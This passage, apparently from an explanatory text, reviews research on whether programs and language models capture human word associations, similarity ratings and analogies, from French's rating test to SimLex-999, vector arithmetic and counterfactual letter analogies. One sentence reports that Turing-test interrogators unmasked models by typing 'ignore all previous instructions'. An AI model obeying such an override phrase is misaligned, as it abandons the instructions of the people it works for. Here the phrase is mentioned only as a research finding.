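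The order of the two words also matters in these questions, unlike in synonym questions. A purse can serve as a weapon, since you can swing it at someone, but a sword can't serve as a purse. Mutual information is the same whichever word comes first. A synonym question also requires only that the right option score higher than the other three, while French's interrogator compares a whole set of ratings, including those in the middle of the scale.

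Methods that use word vectors can rate a phrase nobody has written before, because they don't need to find its two words together. *Understanding Karma Police*, a 2016 paper on how plausible people find new noun compounds, describes one that builds a vector for a whole phrase and compares it with the vector for its main noun. "Sweet cake" stays close to "cake", while "muscular cake" is further away. This closeness was the best predictor of people's plausibility judgements in a study of new adjective-noun phrases.

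### Discarding the questions the program gets right

French and Labiouse also argue that a well-informed interrogator would unmask PMI-IR even if it answered many of the questions as people do. She would run it on her whole list before the test, discard the questions it got right, and ask only the rest.

This would work against a known program that always gives the same answers. Discarding questions that counting can answer is also reasonable if the aim is to detect counting, since control items serve the same purpose. But failing such a test doesn't show that a machine lacks human experience. A machine could answer each question by repeating the rating of a randomly chosen person from the interrogator's own poll. All its ratings would be human ratings, but some would be far from the average because people differ. If the interrogator saw the ratings in advance and kept only the questions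 with those outlying ones, the machine would fail, and so would French himself if she chose questions for him in the same way.

French and Labiouse also retreat from French's original claim that a machine without human experience would fail a broad set of these questions. They now claim only that every such machine will fail some of them, and that an interrogator can find out which. They say a machine that leaves nothing on the interrogator's list would prove them wrong. A fairer test would let the interrogator study the machine as much as she likes, but then require her to choose new questions without seeing its answers.

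### Baby boy and goat sky

Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, gave language models the simpler task of judging whether two nouns make sense as a single idea, as "baby boy" does and "goat sky" doesn't. The phrases and human ratings came from *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012). Graves and colleagues combined 500 common nouns in every possible way, looked for the combinations in a large collection of text, and reversed meaningful phrases to make nonsense ones, so that "beach ball" became "ball beach". They had 150 people rate subsets of the phrases from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Riccardi and Desai dropped the 392 phrases with middling ratings, keeping 1,768.

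The reversed phrases make good control items for PMI-IR, which counts two words as being together in either order and so can't distinguish "beach ball" from "ball beach". But a program that counted each exact phrase might do well, because the meaningful phrases were ones that occur in text.

For each phrase, Riccardi and Desai used the human ratings to estimate how likely a person would be to give a rating as unusual as the model's. They counted the model's rating as a failure if that probability was below 5%, so a typical person should fail on roughly one phrase in twenty. GPT-4 failed on 23%, Bard on 43% and GPT-3.5 on 49%. GPT-4 did better when it only had to answer "makes sense" or "nonsense". On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 on all the phrases and 0.90 on those that people agreed about most.

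One of the test's designers described a later round in the Sun Journal. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best among the models on the yes-or-no version, but scored well below people. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

Some of the failures on the Two Word Test may also not be mistakes. The test's designer acknowledges that the task is subjective. A model might rate "goat sky" as making some sense because clouds can be shaped like goats. French and Labiouse describe people making much the same kind of connection between banana splits and medicine, but on this test it can count against the model.

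### Ratings from recent models

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to French's rating game, although it uses ordinary words rather than odd pairings. The researchers asked 21 language models to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they related each of 751 English nouns to 14 dimensions of meaning. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a mean correlation of 0.76 with average human ratings, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.78. The next six models were within 0.04 of it.

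French's scoring rule would favour a model like this. His interrogator picks the candidate whose ratings are closer to the average, but individual people's ratings often differ noticeably from it. Suppose people rate dry leaves 4 on average as hiding places, with most individuals about two points higher or lower. If a machine is usually only one point off, the interrogator will usually take it for the human. French assumed that the machine's errors would be much larger than the ordinary differences between people. That no longer seems true for the ratings in *The Grounding Gap*.

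The same models did much worse when they had to generate properties of the words. The best correlation with people was about 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.97. So a model can rate associations that someone else suggests much as people do, but produce rather different associations of its own.

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) reports that people rated whole sentences by GPT-5 about as meaningful as those by other people, and couldn't reliably tell which were which.

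### Passing the Turing test

French's larger prediction was that no machine without human experience would pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had students and paid online participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, so they were not just guessing. Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5 was chosen in only 36%. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 was chosen in 59%.

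Questions about human experiences were among the least useful to the interrogators. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text contains so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or commands like "ignore all previous instructions".

Unlike the expert French had in mind, these interrogators did not arrive with a list of questions and people's average answers. Some evidence suggests that judges with the right experience can do better. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. ChatGPT 5.2 passed their own test, which they ran in Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose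 the machine and three were undecided. In the 14 rounds where judges relied on signs of bodily or situated experience, they did no better than chance. Both samples are small, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

### What is left of French's claim

French was right that nobody could type in all the associations, but he wrongly concluded that a machine would have to live a human life to acquire them. Language models learned them in training. Turney saw that a machine could learn them from text, though his program was too crude to show how far this approach could go. Many current models also learn from pictures, so their success doesn't prove that text alone is enough, but none of them has had human experiences such as eating a banana split or having tonsils removed.

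The failures with lawyers and parents' names were specific to simple counting by a program that ignored word order and most of the surrounding sentence. French and Labiouse thought it "most likely, impossible" that more elaborate work with co-occurrences would get much further, but results from recent models are strong evidence against that forecast.

French had begun to allow for this by 2012. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, he asks readers to put their palms together, fold down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers will barely move. He doubted that a computer without a body could say what happens, but considered that huge collections of data might let one do so. A language model can learn the answer from text once somebody has written it down. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended that researchers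 stop trying to build machines that pass for human and accept the computer as a useful partner in conversation.

French's point about the seagulls has held up better. Bergen told UC San Diego that the Turing test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. French's method of catching a machine may also still work if the interrogator changes the questions. *The Grounding Gap* suggests that asking what a banana split brings to mind would work better than asking for a rating of it as medicine.

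## Similarity ratings: telling "like" from "goes with"

French's questions paired things that people rarely think of together. Computational linguists have mostly collected ratings of ordinary pairs, such as coffee and cup, and checked how closely a program's scores follow them. For many years they usually used WordSim-353, which Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2001. It contains 353 pairs of words, each with an average human rating from 0 to 10. A program scores every pair, usually by taking the cosine of the two word vectors, and is graded by the rank correlation between its scores and the human averages.

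Many researchers called WordSim-353 a test of similarity, though some of its highly rated word pairs are associated rather than similar. "Coffee" and "cup" score 6.8, higher than "car" and "train". Hill and colleagues point out that cars and trains have wheels, windows and a common purpose, while coffee and cups are only associated. "Movie" and "theater" score 7.7, and "Maradona" and "football" score 8.62, although hardly anyone would call a footballer similar to a sport.

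The raters were following instructions from Finkelstein and colleagues, who asked for a "similarity score" but defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". A low rating for coffee and cup would therefore have been a mistake. The researchers also told raters to count opposites as similar, so failing to tell hot from cold doesn't lower a program's score on this test.

An unfair comparison soon made programs seem better than people. In 2012, Huang and colleagues reported that their vectors correlated with the average ratings at 0.713, while two human raters correlated with each other at only 0.611. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, so it is easier to agree with the average than with another person. If each rating is a shared judgement plus some personal noise, one rater should correlate with the shared judgement at about √0.611, or 0.78. Hill and colleagues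 compared each rater with the average of the others and got 0.756, so the program was slightly worse than a typical rater. When they tested the vectors that Huang's group had put online, the correlation was only 0.623.

Whichever figure is right, it measures agreement with people who were mostly rating association. A program that recorded only association could do very well.

### How SimLex-999 separates the two relations

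Leaving out pairs like coffee and cup doesn't solve the problem. Another group had already made a subset of WordSim-353 that kept only the similar pairs and the completely unrelated ones. In that subset, every pair with a high rating is both similar and associated, and every pair with a low rating is neither, so a program that relies on association still puts them in the right order. To catch such a program, a test needs control pairs that are strongly associated but have low similarity ratings.

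Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to include them. They started from the 72,000 free-association pairs mentioned earlier, where the strength of an association is the share of people who gave the second word on seeing the first. Different people had produced these associations in a different task, so the measure was independent of the similarity ratings. They sampled 900 of these pairs and added 99 unassociated ones, made by pairing up the words at random. The final list has 666 pairs of nouns, 222 of verbs and 111 of adjectives, and includes both abstract and concrete words.

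They then recruited 500 people in the United States to rate the pairs, with about 50 people for each pair. The instructions explained that cup and mug are synonyms and alligator and crocodile nearly so, while car and tyre or car and crash are only related. Before starting, each person had to pick the most similar pair from "bread" and "butter", "bread" and "toast", and "stale" and "bread". Hill and colleagues later dropped 99 raters, six for failing a question of this kind and the others for agreeing too little with everyone else. Dropping raters for low agreement will have raised the agreement figures somewhat. Agreement between two raters was 0.67, and the SimLex-999 website gives 0.78 for one rater against the average of the rest.

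To find out how much the instructions mattered, Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the new instructions. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 for the similar pairs and 0.38 for pairs that were only associated. "Coast" and "shore" score about 9 in both collections, while "clothes" and "closet" score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

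The word vectors of the time did much worse on the new test. Hill and colleagues tried two older sets, from Huang's group and from Collobert and Weston, and a newer one from word2vec, a program that learns vectors by predicting each word's neighbours. They also tried a version of word2vec by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that uses grammatical relations instead of neighbours. The last column is for the third of the SimLex pairs with the strongest associations:

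| Vectors | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | 333 most associated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's group | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Word2vec | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Word2vec with grammar | – | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The similarity ratings of those 333 pairs range from 0.23 for "shrink" and "grow" to 9.80 for "vanish" and "disappear". All the pairs are strongly associated, so association helps little in ranking them by similarity. Word2vec's vectors clearly contained some information about similarity, but those from Huang's group did no better than chance on these pairs, so their good score on WordSim-353 probably came from something else.

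Grammar helped most on the strongly associated pairs. This makes sense, because even in a sentence that contains both words, people drink or spill coffee but hold or break a cup. Narrowing the window from ten words to two had greatly changed the matches for "Hogwarts", but it made almost no difference to word2vec's score.

Later programs did better. According to the website, the best one trained on ordinary text in a single language reached 0.56, one trained on paraphrases reached 0.68, and one that combined several sets of vectors with two lexical databases reached 0.76, which is close to a human rater's score. But lexical databases contain many judgements about which words are alike, so we can't tell from the last score how much a program could learn about similarity from text.

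### Hot, cold and warm

Opposites are the hardest case for a program that relies on association. Hill and colleagues sorted the SimLex pairs by how WordNet relates them and averaged the scores for each relation. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 10, but most association scores are low, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Relation | Similarity | Free association |
|---|---|---|
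| Synonyms | 7.70 | 1.57 |
| Category and direct member | 6.62 | 1.06 |
| Part and whole | 3.93 | 0.89 |
| Opposites | 1.72 | 2.99 |

Opposites are the least similar and most strongly associated pairs in the table. People who see "smart" very often think of "dumb", but they rate the pair's similarity at 0.60.

Comparing vectors doesn't get round this, because opposites fit many of the same contexts. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, give the example of "happy" and "sad", which both go with "person", "feeling" and "day". Here are some made-up counts that show what cosine does with words like these:

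| | water | weather | oven | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| warm | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| cold | 10 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| boiling | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The cosine of "hot" with "warm" is 0.99, with "cold" 0.96, and with "boiling" 0.79. "Cold" scores higher than "boiling" because people often call the weather hot or cold but rarely call it boiling. If we multiply the matching entries in the rows for "hot" and "cold" and add the products, we get 208, of which "water" and "weather" contribute 200.

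The table still contains the information that separates hot from cold. If we use only the columns for "oven" and "ice", the cosine of "hot" with "warm" is 0.98, with "boiling" 0.97, and with "cold" 0.47. But cosine treats every column the same, and a program has no way to identify in advance which columns matter for temperature.

Opposites do not fully explain the low scores. The models did best on the adjectives in SimLex-999, even though so many adjectives have opposites. People also agreed with each other most on adjectives, at 0.79. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the adjectives lie on a single scale, as freezing, cold, warm and hot do.

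### Asking a language model for both ratings

Researchers can explain similarity and relatedness to a language model and ask it to rate word pairs on each, without computing a cosine. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* because they needed ratings for 71,346 word pairs, far more than they could collect from people. They first checked several models on 659 pairs that people had already rated for both relations. They defined relatedness more narrowly than WordSim-353 does, as the link between things that play different parts in the same scene, like a doctor and a hospital. By this definition, "car" and "automobile" are hardly related.

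These are the correlations with the human ratings:

| Model | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.885 | 0.815 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.706 | 0.848 |

Averaging the ratings from DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen gave 0.892 and 0.880, better than any single model on either relation. Grok was the best single model on relatedness and the worst on similarity, so a model can be better at one than the other. Several of these models are small and cheap, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do at least as well.

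Cosine did far worse on the same pairs. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns text into vectors, and the cosine between those vectors had a correlation of 0.35 with similarity and 0.18 with relatedness. These are rank correlations, unlike the figures in the table, but that can't account for such a large gap.

The models' scores may be a little too high. Xiao and colleagues used a long prompt with many worked examples, including similarity ratings of 0.10 for hot and cold and 0.85 for hot and warm, so a model could answer the question about hot and cold by copying. But when they cut the prompt down to bare definitions, DeepSeek's scores fell only to 0.869 and 0.809, so the examples don't explain much of its performance. Xiao and colleagues also chose the prompt by its results on these 659 pairs. The human ratings date from 2016, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

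A perfect score on both collections isn't possible, because people's ratings depend on how researchers explain similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, breakfast and dinner have a similarity of 0.94 in the 659 pairs and 0.15 in SimLex-999. Both are meals, but you can't use one word in place of the other. Xiao and colleagues say that neither score is wrong on its own terms. SimLex's instructions didn't specifically explain how to rate two members of the same category, and Hill and colleagues mention knife and fork as another pair that people could rate as similar or dissimilar.

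French's interrogator looks only at averages, and so can't tell whether a model's ratings also vary the way people's do. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT models rate how related 67 common objects were to one another, and compared the results with ratings from eight people. GPT-4o came closest to the group, but it agreed only moderately with any one person. The researchers ran the models many times, often under different surnames and titles, but the ratings still didn't vary the way people's did.

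### Two searches for synonyms and opposites inside a model

The ratings show that language models can distinguish similarity from association when asked. Two studies from 2026 used probes to look for this distinction in the internal activity of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached rather different conclusions. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to find out what information it carries.

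Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the model's activity over the sentence, and trained a probe to identify the relation. No word in the test pairs appeared in the probe's training pairs. At the best layer, the probe correctly identified 98% of the opposites and 74% of the synonyms, where guessing would get 20%. In GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, the figures were 73% and 54%.

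They also computed cosines for the same kinds of pairs, without the sentences. In the middle layers of Llama, the cosines were nearly the same for synonyms, opposites and unrelated words. Someone who looked only at cosine would have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish them.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, asked whether a word's synonyms, opposites and so on occupy separate regions around it. They used only nouns, and they took the two words of each pair from different sentences, so that the model never saw them together. Their probe computed a score for each relation:

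score = Σ weight(i, j) × first word(i) × second word(j)

Here i and j run over all the positions in the two vectors, and the probe learns a separate table of weights for each relation. If the vectors have length 1, and the weight is 1 for matching positions and 0 for all others, the formula gives the cosine. With other weights, the probe can ignore some positions and emphasise others, as we did with "oven" and "ice".

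Even with this freedom, the probe did poorly. Cao and colleagues scored it on both missed pairs and false alarms, then subtracted the score the same kind of probe got on random vectors. Llama got 0.10 for synonyms and 0.15 for opposites, compared with 0.25 for pairs where the second word names a broader category. They found no clear region for synonyms in any of the models they tested, which they see as possible evidence against the idea that word senses can be learned from the distribution of words alone.

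| | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words | nouns, verbs, adjectives | nouns only |
| Setting | both in one short sentence | two separate sentences |
| Activity used | average over the sentence, every layer | one vector per word, mainly the last layer |
| Score | share of pairs right | misses and false alarms, less a random control |
| Opposites | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms | 0.74 | 0.10 |

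The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.15 is less dramatic than it looks. The order of the relations is easier to compare. Both studies found synonyms hard, but their results conflict on opposites. Diera and Scherp found opposites the easiest relation, while Cao and colleagues found them harder than any relation except synonymy.

The most likely explanation is that when "hot" and "cold" are in the same sentence, the model can compare them as it reads, so the probe only has to detect the result. When they are in different sentences, the probe has to make the comparison itself. A model could therefore be good at recognising opposites without storing a representation of each word that reveals its opposite.

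Each study also has a weakness that favors its result. Many opposites in WordNet differ only by a prefix, like "happy" and "unhappy". A probe could learn to notice "un-" even if the test words were kept out of training, and Diera and Scherp don't report a separate score for pairs without such prefixes. Their probe was also sensitive to wording. When they changed the sentence to "A occurs with B", its average accuracy across relations and layers fell from 72% to 47%, though the best layer stayed accurate.

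Cao and colleagues had the reverse problem, too few examples. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the table for each relation has about 16.8 million weights. To learn the table for opposites, the probe had at most 137 distinct pairs of senses, repeated across different sentences. It could easily fit those pairs without finding a rule that works for new words. This might also explain why an older set of word vectors, with only 300 numbers each and so 90,000 weights per table, did about as well on opposites as Llama's. Cao and colleagues instead suggest that opposites depend more on the particular word than on its context, which the older vectors ignore.

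These scores don't support the larger conclusion about distribution. Bullinaria and Levy found the synonym in all 80 TOEFL items using vectors built only from counts, although that is easier than naming the relation between two words. Cao and colleagues note that their probe can find only regions with straight boundaries, and that they make no claims about how well models do on actual tasks. Someone could settle the conflict over opposites by running one probe on the same noun pairs twice, once with the words together and once apart.

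### When the measure is at fault

A system may score low because of how a researcher gets answers out of it, even if it has the information. The clearest case is in *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), which tested models that turn text into vectors. With single words as input, the cosines from voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with the SimLex ratings, no better than chance. When each word was put in a short phrase, the correlation rose to 0.587, with the same model, word pairs and cosine formula. These models normally process sentences and longer passages, so a single word may be an unusual input for them.

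Other models gained less. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large went from 0.566 to 0.654 on SimLex-999 and from 0.723 to 0.811 on WordSim-353. These scores are for the best phrase, which differed between models and sometimes between tests, so they slightly overstate the gains. Even then, cosine agreed better with WordSim-353, where association counts toward the rating, than with SimLex-999.

Changing the formula can help too. Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to predict both ratings from the OpenAI model's vectors. On the 659 pairs, plain cosine scored 0.35 for similarity and 0.18 for relatedness, while the network scored 0.50 and 0.42. Some of the gain probably came from putting the words into a short phrase first. But cosine produces only one number for each pair, so it can't give coffee and mug a low score for similarity and a high one for relatedness.

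Comparing a model's internal vectors with human judgements is sometimes a better test than asking it questions, because a small model's answers can understate how much it has learned about which words are alike. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, gave 32 language models a task with three words at a time and compared both their answers and their vectors with people's judgements. Even some small models had vectors that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other. Their answers agreed less well, and only the largest models' answers matched people as well as their vectors did.

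## Word analogies: finding "queen" by vector arithmetic

An analogy question consists of a pair of words and the first word of a second pair, and the task is to supply the missing word. For example, the answer to "Man is to woman as king is to what?" is "queen". The answer has to be similar to "king" and differ from it in the way that "woman" differs from "man". Similarity alone isn't enough to find it, because "prince" and "emperor" are also similar to "king".

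Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described a way to answer analogy questions with arithmetic. They reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" was nearest to "Paris". Both papers used vectors learned from text alone.

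In 1973, before these word vectors existed, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is a step from one point to another. If the step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen", the four words are the corners of a parallelogram.

### The hidden step

Here are some vectors made from invented co-occurrence counts:

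| | throne | he | she | bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| king | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| queen | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| prince | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The arithmetic is done column by column:

king − man + woman = (9 − 1 + 1, 6 − 6 + 4, 3 − 4 + 6, 0 − 0 + 0) = (9, 4, 5, 0)

This is what we'd hope for, a word that goes with thrones as much as "king" does but with "she" more than "he". Its cosine with each of the words is:

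- king: 0.97
- queen: 0.91
- prince: 0.85
- woman: 0.68
- man: 0.66

The word nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "king" itself, because the step from "man" to "woman" is short and "queen" differs from "king" in other ways too. For example, people also write about queen bees. The method gives "queen" only because researchers normally exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers.

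The arithmetic still affects the answer in this example. "King" is closer to "prince" (0.94) than to "queen" (0.85), so a program that skipped the arithmetic and chose the nearest neighbour of "king" would have returned "prince".

### Lifting the bar and ignoring the question

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much the results depend on the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers. The test used word2vec vectors and the standard test set from Mikolov's group, which has 19,544 questions about 14 relations, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. Without the rule, the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" 93% of the time and the one in the position of "woman" 5% of the time. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also know not to repeat a word from the question. But researchers had taken the method's success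 as evidence of how the vectors are arranged, and they had added the rule themselves.

Linzen then kept the bar and removed parts of the question. One version left out "man" and looked for the word closest to "king" and "woman" together. Another left out the whole first pair and took the nearest neighbour of "king". These are the overall scores for vectors trained with windows of two, five and ten words on each side:

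| | 2 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full arithmetic | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Without "man" | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| Nearest neighbour of "king" | 11% | 24% | 25% |

A random guess from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right, so 24% is high for a method that has no information about which relation the question tests.

The full method's scores varied widely between relations, from 13% to 90% with the five-word window. It did well on capitals and on comparatives such as "bad" and "worse", and poorly on currencies and on turning adjectives into adverbs. For plurals, just taking the nearest neighbour got 70% right, because the word nearest to "banana" is usually "bananas". Even reversing the step, by adding the example singular and subtracting its plural, got 45% right. A high score on plurals is therefore little evidence that the vectors contain a consistent step from singular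 to plural. Taking the nearest neighbour worked much less well for superlatives.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If one step leads from each capital to its country, the same step backwards should lead from the country to its capital. But accuracy fell from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals, and from 69% to 17% on US cities and their states. The drop for cities is easier to explain, since a state like Illinois has many cities. A country normally has one capital, so the drop for capitals is better evidence that the method had relied partly on which words happened to be neighbours.

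Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion about this method and two others that scored better. They found that all three depended on the words in the question already being close to the answer, and they argued against using such questions to judge word vectors at all.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2014 why closeness matters so much. If all the vectors have length 1, choosing the word nearest to king − man + woman is the same as choosing the word x with the highest value of:

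cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

This follows because multiplying x by a sum gives the same result as multiplying x by each part and adding the results. For the invented vectors, "queen" gets 0.85 − 0.57 + 0.64 = 0.92 and "prince" gets 0.94 − 0.86 + 0.70 = 0.78. The method looks for a word similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man", using three similarity scores of the kind in the previous section. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so the formula doesn't rule out consistent steps, but it shows how a program can get the right answer without them if one of the similarities is high enough. Levy and Goldberg also tried multiplying and dividing the cosines, which raised accuracy by about three percentage points in Linzen's tests.

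### Do some relations have a direction?

Linzen's own figures are the best evidence for the method. The full arithmetic beat the simpler versions on every relation, and with the two-word window it scored more than 40 percentage points higher overall. Similarity to "king", or to "king" and "woman" together, can't explain a gap that large, so subtracting the first word must contribute something. The vectors from the two-word window give the strongest evidence of consistent steps, even though they had the lowest overall score of the three sets.

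Fournier and colleagues (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate the faults of the test from the question of whether the regularities exist. They found that the steps for different pairs are not similar enough for the arithmetic to reach the right word unaided, though they can still point in roughly the same direction. It is unclear why they would, because the mathematical explanations rest on strong assumptions. According to *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), one explanation requires the vectors to be spread evenly through space, and another requires the four words of an analogy to lie in a single plane.

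Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six language models 846 analogy questions that people had already answered in an earlier study. They then had 390 people rate many of the answers from 1 to 7 for how well the second pair matched the first. They measured how close each analogy came to a parallelogram using GloVe, a set of word vectors built from co-occurrence counts. When a model's answers formed better parallelograms than people's answers to the same question, raters tended to prefer the model's. An answer's closeness to the third word in the question did not raise its rating and may have lowered it slightly.

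Liu and colleagues also trained a single adjustment to all the GloVe vectors so that known analogies formed better parallelograms. They first removed every word pair that appeared in the test answers from the training data. With the adjustment, the method's top guess matched a person's answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%. The adjustment therefore carried over to new pairs, which would be hard to explain if each pair had its own direction. But the correlation between fit and rating was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings.

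People's own answers were less orderly than their ratings. A rule that ignored the first pair and ranked words by closeness to the third word predicted those answers better, on average, than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognise a good analogy more reliably than they produce one.

### Comparing the phrases between the words

Turney, who wrote the search-engine program for synonyms, approached analogies differently. Until 2005, the SAT, a college entrance exam in the United States, included analogy questions like this one from Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006). The given pair is "mason : stone", and the options are "teacher : chalk", "carpenter : wood", "soldier : gun", "photograph : camera" and "book : word". The two words in each option are associated, so a program can't find the answer by choosing the most strongly associated pair.

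A program might do better on analogy questions by looking for similar words. Given "mason is to stone", it could choose "carpenter is to wood", because a mason is like a carpenter and stone is like wood. Turney tried six measures of word similarity on 374 SAT questions, scoring each option by how similar its words were to the corresponding words in the question. The best measure, his own synonym program, got 35%, where guessing would get 20%. This approach fails on analogies such as "traffic is to street as water is to riverbed", because traffic isn't much like water.

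People connect the words in these pairs in the same way. Traffic flows over a street, and water flows over a riverbed. Turney's method, latent relational analysis, therefore gives a vector to each pair of words instead of each word. It searches a large body of text for short phrases that contain both words, and counts the patterns that join them, such as "flows over". In case the pair is rare, it also searches for pairs with a synonym replacing one of the words, such as "traffic" and "road". It then smooths the counts with singular value decomposition, as LSA did. To answer a question, it picks the option whose vector is closest to the vector for the question's pair.

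Latent Relational Analysis answered 56% of the 374 SAT analogy questions correctly. College-bound students averaged about 57% on verbal SAT questions in general, not on these 374 specifically. An earlier version of the program, with a fixed list of joining patterns, had scored 47%. In *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis*, Turney reports that the program took nine days to work through the questions and skipped four because it found no phrase containing both words of the pair or any of its variations.

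The 35% result shows that the kinds of word similarity Turney tried don't explain the 56%. Association still could, since the program only counts which words occur together. Counting them for pairs of words is enough to match the average applicant on questions that colleges used to select students. But the program can't learn what cutting does to a stone from the fact that masons and carpenters both "cut" something.

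### Letters in place of words

Language models soon did better on the same questions. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 scored above the estimated student average on Turney's SAT questions. GPT-3 matched or beat people on two other sets of word analogies, and did slightly worse than they did on a fourth.

Word analogies are a weak test of reasoning in a language model, since the model might have seen the questions in training or be helped by the kind of regularities found in word vectors. Webb and colleagues therefore also used analogies between strings of letters, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had devised to study how people make analogies. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter has moved on by one. Harder versions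 double the letters, reverse their order or insert distractions. GPT-3 did better on average than 57 undergraduates. It could also apply the rule to words, changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot".

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Others objected that internet text is full of alphabetical sequences, so a model could continue "i j k" correctly without any general idea of what it means for one thing to follow another. For such cases, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had proposed control items that change the conditions of a familiar task but require the same reasoning.

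Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made items of this kind by changing the alphabet. Suppose "e" and "m" swap places, and the question shows the new alphabet in full. If "f g h i" changes to "f g h j", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k e". Someone using the ordinary alphabet would answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell moved between two and twenty letters, and in some questions used an alphabet of symbols.

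Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models got about 60% right on the ordinary alphabet in this study, according to *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (Stevenson and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier version of Stevenson and colleagues' own study, which included children, models also did worse than people on altered questions.

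Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could follow the order of the new alphabets by asking them which letter came next, and GPT-4 was right nearly every time. The models' mistakes on the analogies also differed from people's. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with j", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

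In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell applied similar controls to two more tests that Webb and colleagues had used to compare models with people. One was to fill in the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of digits, and the other was to choose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third.

| Test | Version | People | GPT-4 |
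|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | original | 72% | 81% |
| | symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| | gap in a random position | 77% | 48% |
| Stories | right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| | right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| | right answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

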